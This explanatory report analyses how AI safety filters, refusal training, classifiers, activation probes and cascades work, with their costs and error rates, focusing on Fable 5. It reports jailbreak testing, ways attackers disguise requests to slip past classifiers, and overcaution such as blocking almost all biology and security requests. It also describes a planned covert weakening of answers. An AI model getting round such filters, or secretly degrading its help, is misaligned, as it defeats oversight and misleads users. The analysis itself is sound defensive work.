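A rule about hacking can often separate helpful from harmful work by the step involved, such as finding a flaw or exploiting it. In biology, helpful and harmful work may share most of their steps. Anthropic uses two examples to explain why its filters block so much legitimate research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They also isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

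A rule that blocks all requests about growing dangerous pathogens would also block vaccine research, but if the rule made an exception for vaccines, people making weapons could claim to be working on one. Anthropic expects the more sophisticated attackers to do this, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes would employ people who know enough to make a weapons question look like legitimate research.

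At launch, Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. On August 7, it narrowed the block so that Fable 5 can explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the same figure more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on harmless medical and elementary questions.

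The new line depends more on how advanced the work is than on its purpose. Fable 5 answers a patient's question about a blood test, while Opus 5 answers a vaccine researcher's. This is a reasonable way to limit harm, because an explanation of a blood test is no use to someone making a weapon. But it denies the better model to the people whose work could benefit most from it. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and plans to give vetted researchers access by a separate route.

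The line also depends on Opus 5 being less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology. On Anthropic's automated chemistry and biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. If that judgement is wrong, or if a later Opus model matches Mythos 5, sending virology questions to Opus instead will prevent little harm.

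### Judging the user or the answer

Rules can be based on why the user wants something or on what the answer contains. People routinely use the first approach. For example, a locksmith called by someone locked out of a flat will want to know whether the caller lives there.

A stated bad intention is useful evidence, because hardly anyone would invent one. If a user asks how to disable a doorbell camera and adds that it belongs to a former partner, the model should refuse an otherwise ordinary request. A stated good intention is much weaker evidence, since an attacker can type "I have permission to test this system" as easily as anyone else. Models can also give such claims too much weight. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

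A content-based rule allows or blocks an answer according to what a reader could do with it, whoever they are. OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, follow this approach. OpenAI had trained earlier models mainly to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. With safe completions, it trains a model to be as helpful as it can within limits on what its answer may contain. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer.

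Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless locks. A model that can only answer fully or refuse has to guess whether the question comes from a worried owner or a thief. A safe completion doesn't require that guess. It could explain that thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house, and recommend keeping the key in a shielded pouch, without describing how to build the relay. That gives an owner almost everything they need while giving a thief little help.

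Answering only in general terms works well if the harmless purpose needs less detail than the harmful one. It doesn't work for a vaccine researcher, because growing a virus for a vaccine takes the same precise instructions as growing it for a weapon. A content-based rule must therefore either withhold those instructions from the researcher or also allow them for someone making a weapon.

Content-based rules also ignore who is asking, although how much an answer helps someone do harm depends on who they are. The people writing these rules have to assume a typical user, but an answer that would do little for a novice might save an expert a month of work.

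Anthropic has taken the content-based approach further in some products by restricting the form of the output. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a particular kind of result, such as a patch or a security alert. Users of these tools never write to the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's own Claude Security scans a business customer's code with Mythos 5 and lists each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix.

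These tools don't need to judge the user's intent, and they make it harder to steer the model towards something harmful. Their output can still be harmful, however. Anthropic notes elsewhere that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns. The risk is greatest with open-source code, which an attacker can copy and submit as easily as its maintainers can.

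### Tasks that nobody listed

Every approach so far depends on someone having thought of the harmful task. Researchers have tried to make lists of harms more complete by drawing on more sources. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted risks by hand from eight government regulations and 16 company policies in the European Union, the United States and China. They sorted the risks into four levels, with four broad groups divided into 16 narrower ones, then 45, and finally 314 specific risks.

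Zeng and colleagues then checked three existing benchmarks against the 45 third-level categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combined eight earlier benchmarks, covered 32. None covered automated decisions about people, although the regulations from all three places mention them. When they gave models a person's financial details and asked whether that person should get a loan, most models decided without any warning about using the result in real life.

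The benchmark consists of 5,694 prompts, and a model's main score is the share it refuses. Scores for 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A higher score counted as safer, though Zeng and colleagues noted that refusing everything may not be ideal. One prompt asks how to reverse-engineer a program to find and exploit its hidden flaws. Fable 5's rules would treat finding flaws differently from exploiting them, but on this benchmark a model scores higher for refusing both. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer would have worked, so it can't show how the range of requests that are unsafe for a model to answer grows as the model becomes more capable.

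A list taken from laws and policies can include only harms that lawmakers and companies had already worried about. More detail doesn't solve this, and can make it worse if a filter treats anything outside the 314 entries as safe. The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry group MLCommons, uses twelve much broader categories, including violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. It puts hacking under non-violent crimes, with theft and fraud. A new kind of scam still counts as fraud, but "non-violent crimes" is too broad to help decide whether a user may search compiled programs for flaws.

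A company can write detailed rules for known dangers and a general principle for the rest, for example that a model should refuse tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. The filter then has to apply the principle to unfamiliar tasks, or follow a new rule as soon as someone writes it.

### Tests with new rules and specialist language

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow moderation rules that change with the setting. They wrote rules for four settings and asked more than 20 models to judge 2,000 comments under those rules. For example, players in a video-game tournament's chat may insult each other, but not about gender, while a shopping site forbids all insults. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed.

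The models did best where the rules matched ordinary manners. On the shopping site, 72% of the violations GPT-4.1 reported were correct, compared with 51% in the game chat. Dong and colleagues suspect that the models reacted to offensive words even when the rules permitted them. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Borderline examples seem to help, but not enough to overcome a model's existing tendencies.

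Dong and colleagues also argue that longer reasoning can make models worse at following rules. Their results on changing rules are mixed. Turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek-v3.1's score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Both models did clearly worse with reasoning on a separate task, naming every violation in a comment that might contain several.

That task showed how an average can hide failures on rare harms. The 1,400 comments included 575 with insults but only 34 about drug abuse. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's reports that are correct with the share of violations it finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when they pooled all the violations, which gave common ones more weight, and 0.54 when they counted each category equally. The lower figure is more relevant to dangerous requests because they are a tiny part of what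 people send.

The models tested were from 2025 and were judging rude comments, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's filters handle requests for exploits. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1, had also helped label the comments, which may have inflated their scores. The result is most relevant to filters that receive their rules as written instructions. Retraining a filter for each new rule may give better results, but it takes longer.

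Filters can also miss harmful requests that use specialist language. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with deception, but a filter that can't interpret the term may classify the request as harmless. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for finance, medicine and law and compares it with others on 2,275 test items. The table gives some of the F1 scores, out of 100.

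| Filter | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Choi and colleagues take the near-zero scores as a sign that general moderation services are badly limited in specialist fields. Vocabulary is probably only part of the reason, since a polite question about hiding losses also fits none of these services' usual categories well. When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without its specialist examples, it still scored 85.3 on requests, which was eight points lower than with them but far above the moderation services.

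Specialist training did not make ExpGuard worse at ordinary moderation. On existing public tests, it averaged 85.7 for requests, compared with 84.2 for WildGuard. However, its specialist training and test items came from much the same process, in which GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around technical terms from Wikipedia and three other models labelled them. That gives ExpGuard an advantage on the specialist test over filters that had never seen such material, and real users may phrase their requests differently.

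The labels are less certain outside finance. Authors with banking experience checked the financial items and agreed closely with the models, but no specialists checked the medical or legal ones. Some labels are also debatable. One request is for instructions on how to place bets with several bookmakers so that the differences in their odds guarantee a profit. The dataset marks it as harmful even though, according to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal and many betting sites merely forbid it.

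## How refusals and filters are built, and what they cost

To enforce a rule against writing ransomware, a company must build it into a system that can act on a request within seconds. Companies have four main ways to do this: train the model itself to refuse, place smaller classifiers around it, attach detectors to its internal activity, or have a slower model read and apply the written policy. OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these methods because they fail in different ways and their costs differ greatly.

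### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model that writes the answers. The developer collects requests, grades possible answers against its policy, and adjusts the model to make answers with high grades more likely. Once in use, the model needs only the conversation as input and produces a full answer, a partial one or a refusal. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model would have written a reply anyway.

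For biology, OpenAI trained Astra on real traffic, invented conversations and mixtures of the two, drawing on threat scenarios. For cybersecurity, OpenAI added practice environments based on real tasks, since an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. It also used attacker models to write jailbreaks and trained Astra to resist them.

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts probably accounts for some of the gap. According to the Astra system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise particular attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

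Even with a failure rate of 8.5%, someone who tried ten prompts picked at random from the set would get at least one past the model's refusals about 59% of the time, since $1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$. They would also have to get past the filters around the model, which OpenAI leaves out when it tests refusals.

OpenAI's biology tests also use deliberately difficult requests, and they measure needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

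| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use: handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra gave unsafe answers to 2 in 1,000 severe requests, compared with 57 for Sol, but it refused 22 in 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 11.

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Researchers at the AI safety centre CeSIA tested this in early 2025 for *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. They asked models whether a prompt was harmful, and separately sent them the same prompt as an ordinary request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its judgement on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 each contradicted theirs on more than half. In some of these cases, the model refused a prompt it had called harmless.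 These models are old, but the result explains how a separate check can help even if it is no more capable than the model it guards.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to make a filter from a written "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and acceptable content. A language model generates many example requests and answers for each category. The researchers create variations on these, add a large pool of harmless text, and train a smaller language model to tell harmful text from harmless text. When a new danger appears, they can add a category and generate examples of it without waiting for anyone to attempt it. Anthropic later rewrote a constitution of this kind for Fable 5's biology filter.

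The original system used two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5% and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Its weakness was that neither classifier read the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers could disguise a request or an answer so that it looked harmless by itself. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. If a jailbreak damages the answers this badly, the request may remain outside the unsafe request space even though the filter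 has failed. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a determined attacker could find an attack that does less damage.

Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, reads each part of the answer together with the request. To compare the systems, Anthropic invited outside testers to try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in 226,000 on the new one. The new classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the answers.

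### Detectors that read internal activity

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers contain information about what the text means. A linear probe is a very small detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

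$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

$a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. First, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not set it off. Second, they gave the most weight to the places where the probe's score was highest. They did this because each training label covers a whole conversation. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about the history of chemistry, but only one might go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph. With the new weighting, the probe could learn to score the opening as harmless and the later text as harmful.

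Probes take little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the best probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which makes it better suited to a first check than a final decision. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The researchers chose how much weight to give each using the same data they tested on, which can make the combination look better than it is, although equal weights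 did nearly as well.

A probe works only for the model it was made for. OpenAI, which uses similar detectors to pause Astra's answers, has to train and tune them separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. Building a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a model over the internet can't add its own.

### Models that read the policy

Changing the rules of a classifier or a probe usually means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model released in two sizes in October 2025, instead takes the policy as part of its input. A ticket website could give it a page of rules about touts along with a user's message, and the model would apply the rules and return a label with its reasoning. The website could change the rules just by editing the page.

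OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested how well models could apply several policies to the same text. A model got credit only if it gave the right label under every policy.

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
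| gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the larger version | 32.5% |

The scoring is harsh because a text counts as correct only if every label is right. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 59%. Still, these models get at least one label wrong on about half the texts, so a company would be unwise to let one of them ban users without another check.

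OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than the model, especially on complex risks. The model's stated reasoning can also include invented material, such as rules that aren't in the policy, so moderators can't rely on it to explain a decision.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes sends the user an answer before the check is finished. This shortens the wait, but the user may read something harmful before the system intervenes.

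### A cheap check on everything

A cascade runs an inexpensive check on every request and a costly one only on what the first check flags. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the first passes on a share $p$ of requests, the expected cost per request is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units of compute per request, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that 1.3, so passing on less traffic would save little. Even if it passed on nothing, the cascade would still use 1 unit per request.

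The researchers therefore replaced the first classifier with a probe, which brought $c_1$ close to zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total compute fell to about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, roughly an eighth of what it had been. Almost all of that compute is proportional to $p$, the share of traffic passed on, so doubling $p$ roughly doubles the total.

That share depends on what the rules cover. The first check in OpenAI's system flags requests by topic, so it sends even a pupil's biology homework on cell division to the next check. Anthropic's first check flags apparent attempts to get harmful material. As models improve and more kinds of request become dangerous, either kind of check will send on more requests. A filter for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons can ignore nearly all traffic, but a filter for hacking has to examine a good deal of ordinary programming.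 If $p$ rose from 5.5% to 30%, the cost in the example would rise from 0.165 to 0.9.

In a two-stage filter, the second check sees only the requests that the first one flags, so it can't catch what the first misses. If the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 93%. The first check should therefore be oversensitive, since a false alarm only sends the request to the second check. Anthropic set its first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected.

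The table follows the cost of Anthropic's filters from one design to the next, with the older two-classifier system set to 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

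The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. A newer, more efficient second classifier alone would have cut the cost by a factor of three. If the older system added about 23% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two older systems were not identical.

The last system also has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but testers found only one, which is too few to establish that it is safer than the cascade before it. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The evidence that the last system costs less is much stronger, because Anthropic ran it alongside a month of real traffic. The tests show no sign that the savings weakened its protection.

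OpenAI has given a much higher figure for monitoring its own models during research, which uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. This monitoring follows an agent's actions and reasoning over a whole task to catch unauthorised behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how much computing it takes to moderate users.

### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the answer. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compares three places to do this. It uses 1,250 conversations about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and repeats the comparison on a public dataset.

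Checking only the answer left users with the most useful replies, because the model often handled a worrying request safely on its own. Checking both the request and the answer exposed users to less harm. A check on the final answer comes too late if an agent has already sent an email or broken into a server. Checking the answer before showing it also makes users wait.

A system can also rewrite a flagged answer and run the filter again. Hu and colleagues found that this let the system answer in most of the turns it would otherwise have blocked. Users saw the same number of harmful answers as with blocking, though the sample was too small to establish that the two methods are equally safe. Some rewrites left out support information that a person in distress might have needed.

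The cascade formula applies to time as well as computing. In Microsoft's own tests, rewriting took 0.467 seconds on average and happened on 9.6% of turns, so it added an average of 0.045 seconds per turn. A few people wait much longer than that. In the public version of the test, one rewrite in ten took more than 3.8 seconds.

Rewriting works better for offensive or upsetting answers than for technical ones. An exploit rewritten so that it no longer works is also useless to a legitimate security tester.

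Falling back to an older model limits the damage from false positives, because the user still gets an answer. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 can be set either to refuse flagged requests or to hand them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because the filters sent the work to Opus 4.8. Fallback therefore limits attackers to the older model's abilities, which are still substantial.

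A flag can also change how the system treats a user's later requests. Astra has a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, under which it refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do. It scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers in biology under the stricter rules.

*FlexGuard* (2026) found that lowering the score at which a classifier blocks is an unreliable way to get the same effect, because filters that perform well at one level of strictness can do much worse at another. A filter trained only to separate harmful from harmless content may never have learned to rank the borderline cases. *FlexGuard* instead trains a filter to score how severe the risk is, so that each company can choose its own cut-off.

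Suspending or banning an account is the harshest response. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts a coarse tool and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give weakened answers to some requests without telling users. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described new interventions that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests for help building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

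Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would accelerate other developers' work on powerful models without comparable safeguards, and it wanted to prevent this. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but such a ban restrains only people who intend to obey it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic would find it hard to identify competitors among the many AI researchers who use its coding tool. A filter that judges the request can work without identifying the sender.

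Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. He thought the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits could hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

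Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports concern that the hidden limits would prevent academic research.

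Secrecy has a practical advantage, because someone trying to evade a filter learns from a visible refusal that they have to try again. But secrecy also hides the filter's mistakes. A student whose training program runs badly can't tell whether Fable 5 made an error or gave a deliberately weakened answer, so they can't report a false positive. Only 300 requests in a million would have received a weakened answer, but anyone who got a poor answer about AI research would have had reason to wonder whether theirs was one of them.

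Anthropic gave up the secrecy the day after the launch. It apologised, told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. According to a revised system card dated June 11, the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The restriction stayed in place, so the change did little to address Howard's or Neyshabur's objections. Anthropic maintains that the filter is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

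### Whether filters improve as models do

A more capable model may understand requests better and so be better at spotting harmful ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested this by comparing specialised filters on the market with general models that were given only an instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The test set had 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. The general models did better overall on a score that gave equal weight to catching harmful prompts and leaving harmless ones alone.

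Some of the specialised filters seemed to react more to a prompt's form than to its content. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was written like a jailbreak, but missed plain questions about making a bomb. Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. The comparison is a little unfair, since their makers designed them mainly to spot jailbreaks and similar tricks, but the researchers reply that a filter in real use has to handle both kinds of prompt.

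The tests could not include the private filters of the large AI companies, and the general models used date from 2024 and early 2025. Another objection is that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computing. A cascade avoids most of that increase by sending only a small share of requests to the large model.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared six general models with four dedicated filters on the same material and gives a less favourable picture of the general models. One general model flagged 85% of harmless content and another missed 54% of harmful content, while the dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms. OLMo-2-7B, one of the small general models, let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and two other small models flagged it correctly.

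Model size probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since CeSIA used leading models of the time. The dedicated filters in *Safety-Flag* had a different weakness. One of them, ShieldGemma, raised few false alarms, but it covers only four types of harm and missed most of the harmful material in a dataset with a wider range.

Developers can also combine general ability with special training. In OpenAI's test with several policies, training for moderation raised the larger gpt-oss model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, slightly ahead of GPT-5. ExpGuard's results in finance, medicine and law also suggest that specialised examples help. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own small general models, so each new generation of these models gives it a better starting point.

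A filter still has to use much less compute than the model it guards, so it will usually be less capable. It can still catch harm that is easy to recognise, but it may miss a protein design or a piece of code that only an expert could tell is dangerous. Probes may narrow this gap because they draw on the guarded model's own processing of the text. Cunningham and colleagues tested them only on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and on questions about weapons, so it isn't yet clear whether probes improve as the guarded model does.

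## What errors cost when every request is checked

A filter for harmful requests also checks many harmless ones, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose people send a model 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and flags about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags are correct.

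Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If a share $\pi$ of all requests is harmful, and the filter flags a share $s$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When harmful requests are this rare, $f$ matters far more than $s$. Catching every harmful request would add only 50 correct flags, while halving $f$ would remove 250,000 wrong ones.

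A second check on the flagged requests makes the flags much more accurate. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones, about 900 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones stay flagged, so about 15% of the flags are now correct. But the two checks together miss about 100 harmful requests, instead of the 50 missed by the first check alone.

This calculation assumes that the checks' errors are independent, so a harmless request flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless request to be flagged by the second. That assumption is optimistic if both checks were trained on similar examples. A novelist's question about a poison might set off both for the same reason. If the second check repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 50,000 harmless requests would still be flagged, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

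The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does with flagged requests. If it sends them to a weaker model, the 5,000 harmless ones affected are one request in 20,000. If it bans the senders, it would punish five or six innocent people for every guilty one. The company could also have people review the 5,900 requests that both checks flag, but they could hardly review the 500,000 that the first check flags.

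The misses are much harder to count. After the first check, 50 harmful requests remain among the more than 99 million that the filter let through, and a random sample of a million of those would probably contain none. Attackers also don't report their successes, whereas users complain about false positives. Companies therefore measure misses on test sets with a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic has. On a test set that is half harmful, more than 99% of this filter's flags would be right, and its F1 score would be about 97 out of 100, compared with 0.4 out of 100 on the real traffic in the example.

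### The safety margin

Many filters give each request a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a company blocks by deliberately setting the threshold low.

The threshold should sit where the expected costs of the two errors balance. With $h$ again for the harm from answering an attacker and $v$ for the value of answering anyone else, that is the score at which the probability $p$ that a request is harmful is

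$$p = \frac{v}{v+h}$$

For a request at the blocking threshold, the expected cost of blocking it must equal the expected cost of allowing it. The total costs of the two kinds of error don't have to be equal. In a made-up example, blocking a harmless request costs €1, while missing a harmful one costs €500 if the model is weak and €5,000 if it is strong.

| Chance that the request is harmful | Number of requests | Expected cost of allowing one: weak model | Expected cost of allowing one: strong model |
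|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | €250 | €2,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | €5 | €50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | €0.50 | €5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | €0.005 | €0.05 |

With the weak model, the company should block the first two groups, which include 1,040 harmless requests. With the strong model, it should also block the third group, which stops ten more harmful requests but raises the number of harmless ones blocked to 11,030. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, and the company should block more requests with the strong model only because each harmful request that gets through does more harm.

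A stronger model's answers are also more useful to honest users, so $v$ rises too. If $h$ and $v$ both rose tenfold, the threshold would not change. Fallback keeps $v$ down because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. A better filter can also shrink the margin without adding risk, by moving harmless requests out of the doubtful groups.

Anthropic's choices follow this pattern. It set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology questions that trigger a fallback when sent to Fable 5 do not trigger one when sent to Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology.

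The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the threshold may reach only the harmless tasks in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. A test that uses only ordinary requests would count the blocked tasks as errors and would not measure this benefit.

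### Fable 5's biology filter

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic set a very wide safety margin by blocking almost all biology questions. Its tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and the company accepted many false positives so that it could release the model early.

The launch average, with fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, didn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed across subjects. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the average, but biologists couldn't use the model for their work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

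Security researchers complained as well. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

Some users reported that even a greeting set off the filters. This may be because the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never typed can therefore cause a block.

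A single error can also affect later requests. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the filter again. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, so honest biologists pay the same charge as attackers when the filter blocks them.

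According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but kept the block on professional virology, toxicology and molecular design. Roughly 150 of every 1,000 requests that used to fall back still did. Biology remained closed to most researchers in the field, although the article's headline was about Anthropic reopening it.

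Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that the new filter misses, or the size of the test. The drop in fallbacks could come from a more accurate filter or a looser threshold, and without the miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Greater accuracy plausibly explains most of the drop, because the new rules are detailed and a question about a cholesterol reading is easy to separate from one about growing a virus.

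### What the published figures count

Press reports and Anthropic's own announcements give several figures for Fable's errors that seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% of sessions | Fallbacks of every kind on Fable 5 at launch |
| 0.03% of traffic | Requests affected by the separate limit on AI development |
| 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after the August revision |
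| 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per coding session on Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5's earlier filters |
| 0% to 0.59% | Harmless requests that Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse by themselves, without the filters |

We therefore can't infer anything about biology from the 0.03% that Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions counted every fallback, but The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* presents it as the rate for greetings.

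Anthropic repeated the 85% figure when it launched Fable 5.1 in September, referring to the August revision and not to a further cut. A second 85% cut would have left about 2% of the original fallbacks instead of 15%. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

The same launch announcement calls the 60% reduction a drop in false positives, although part of it comes from the new rule on searching source code.

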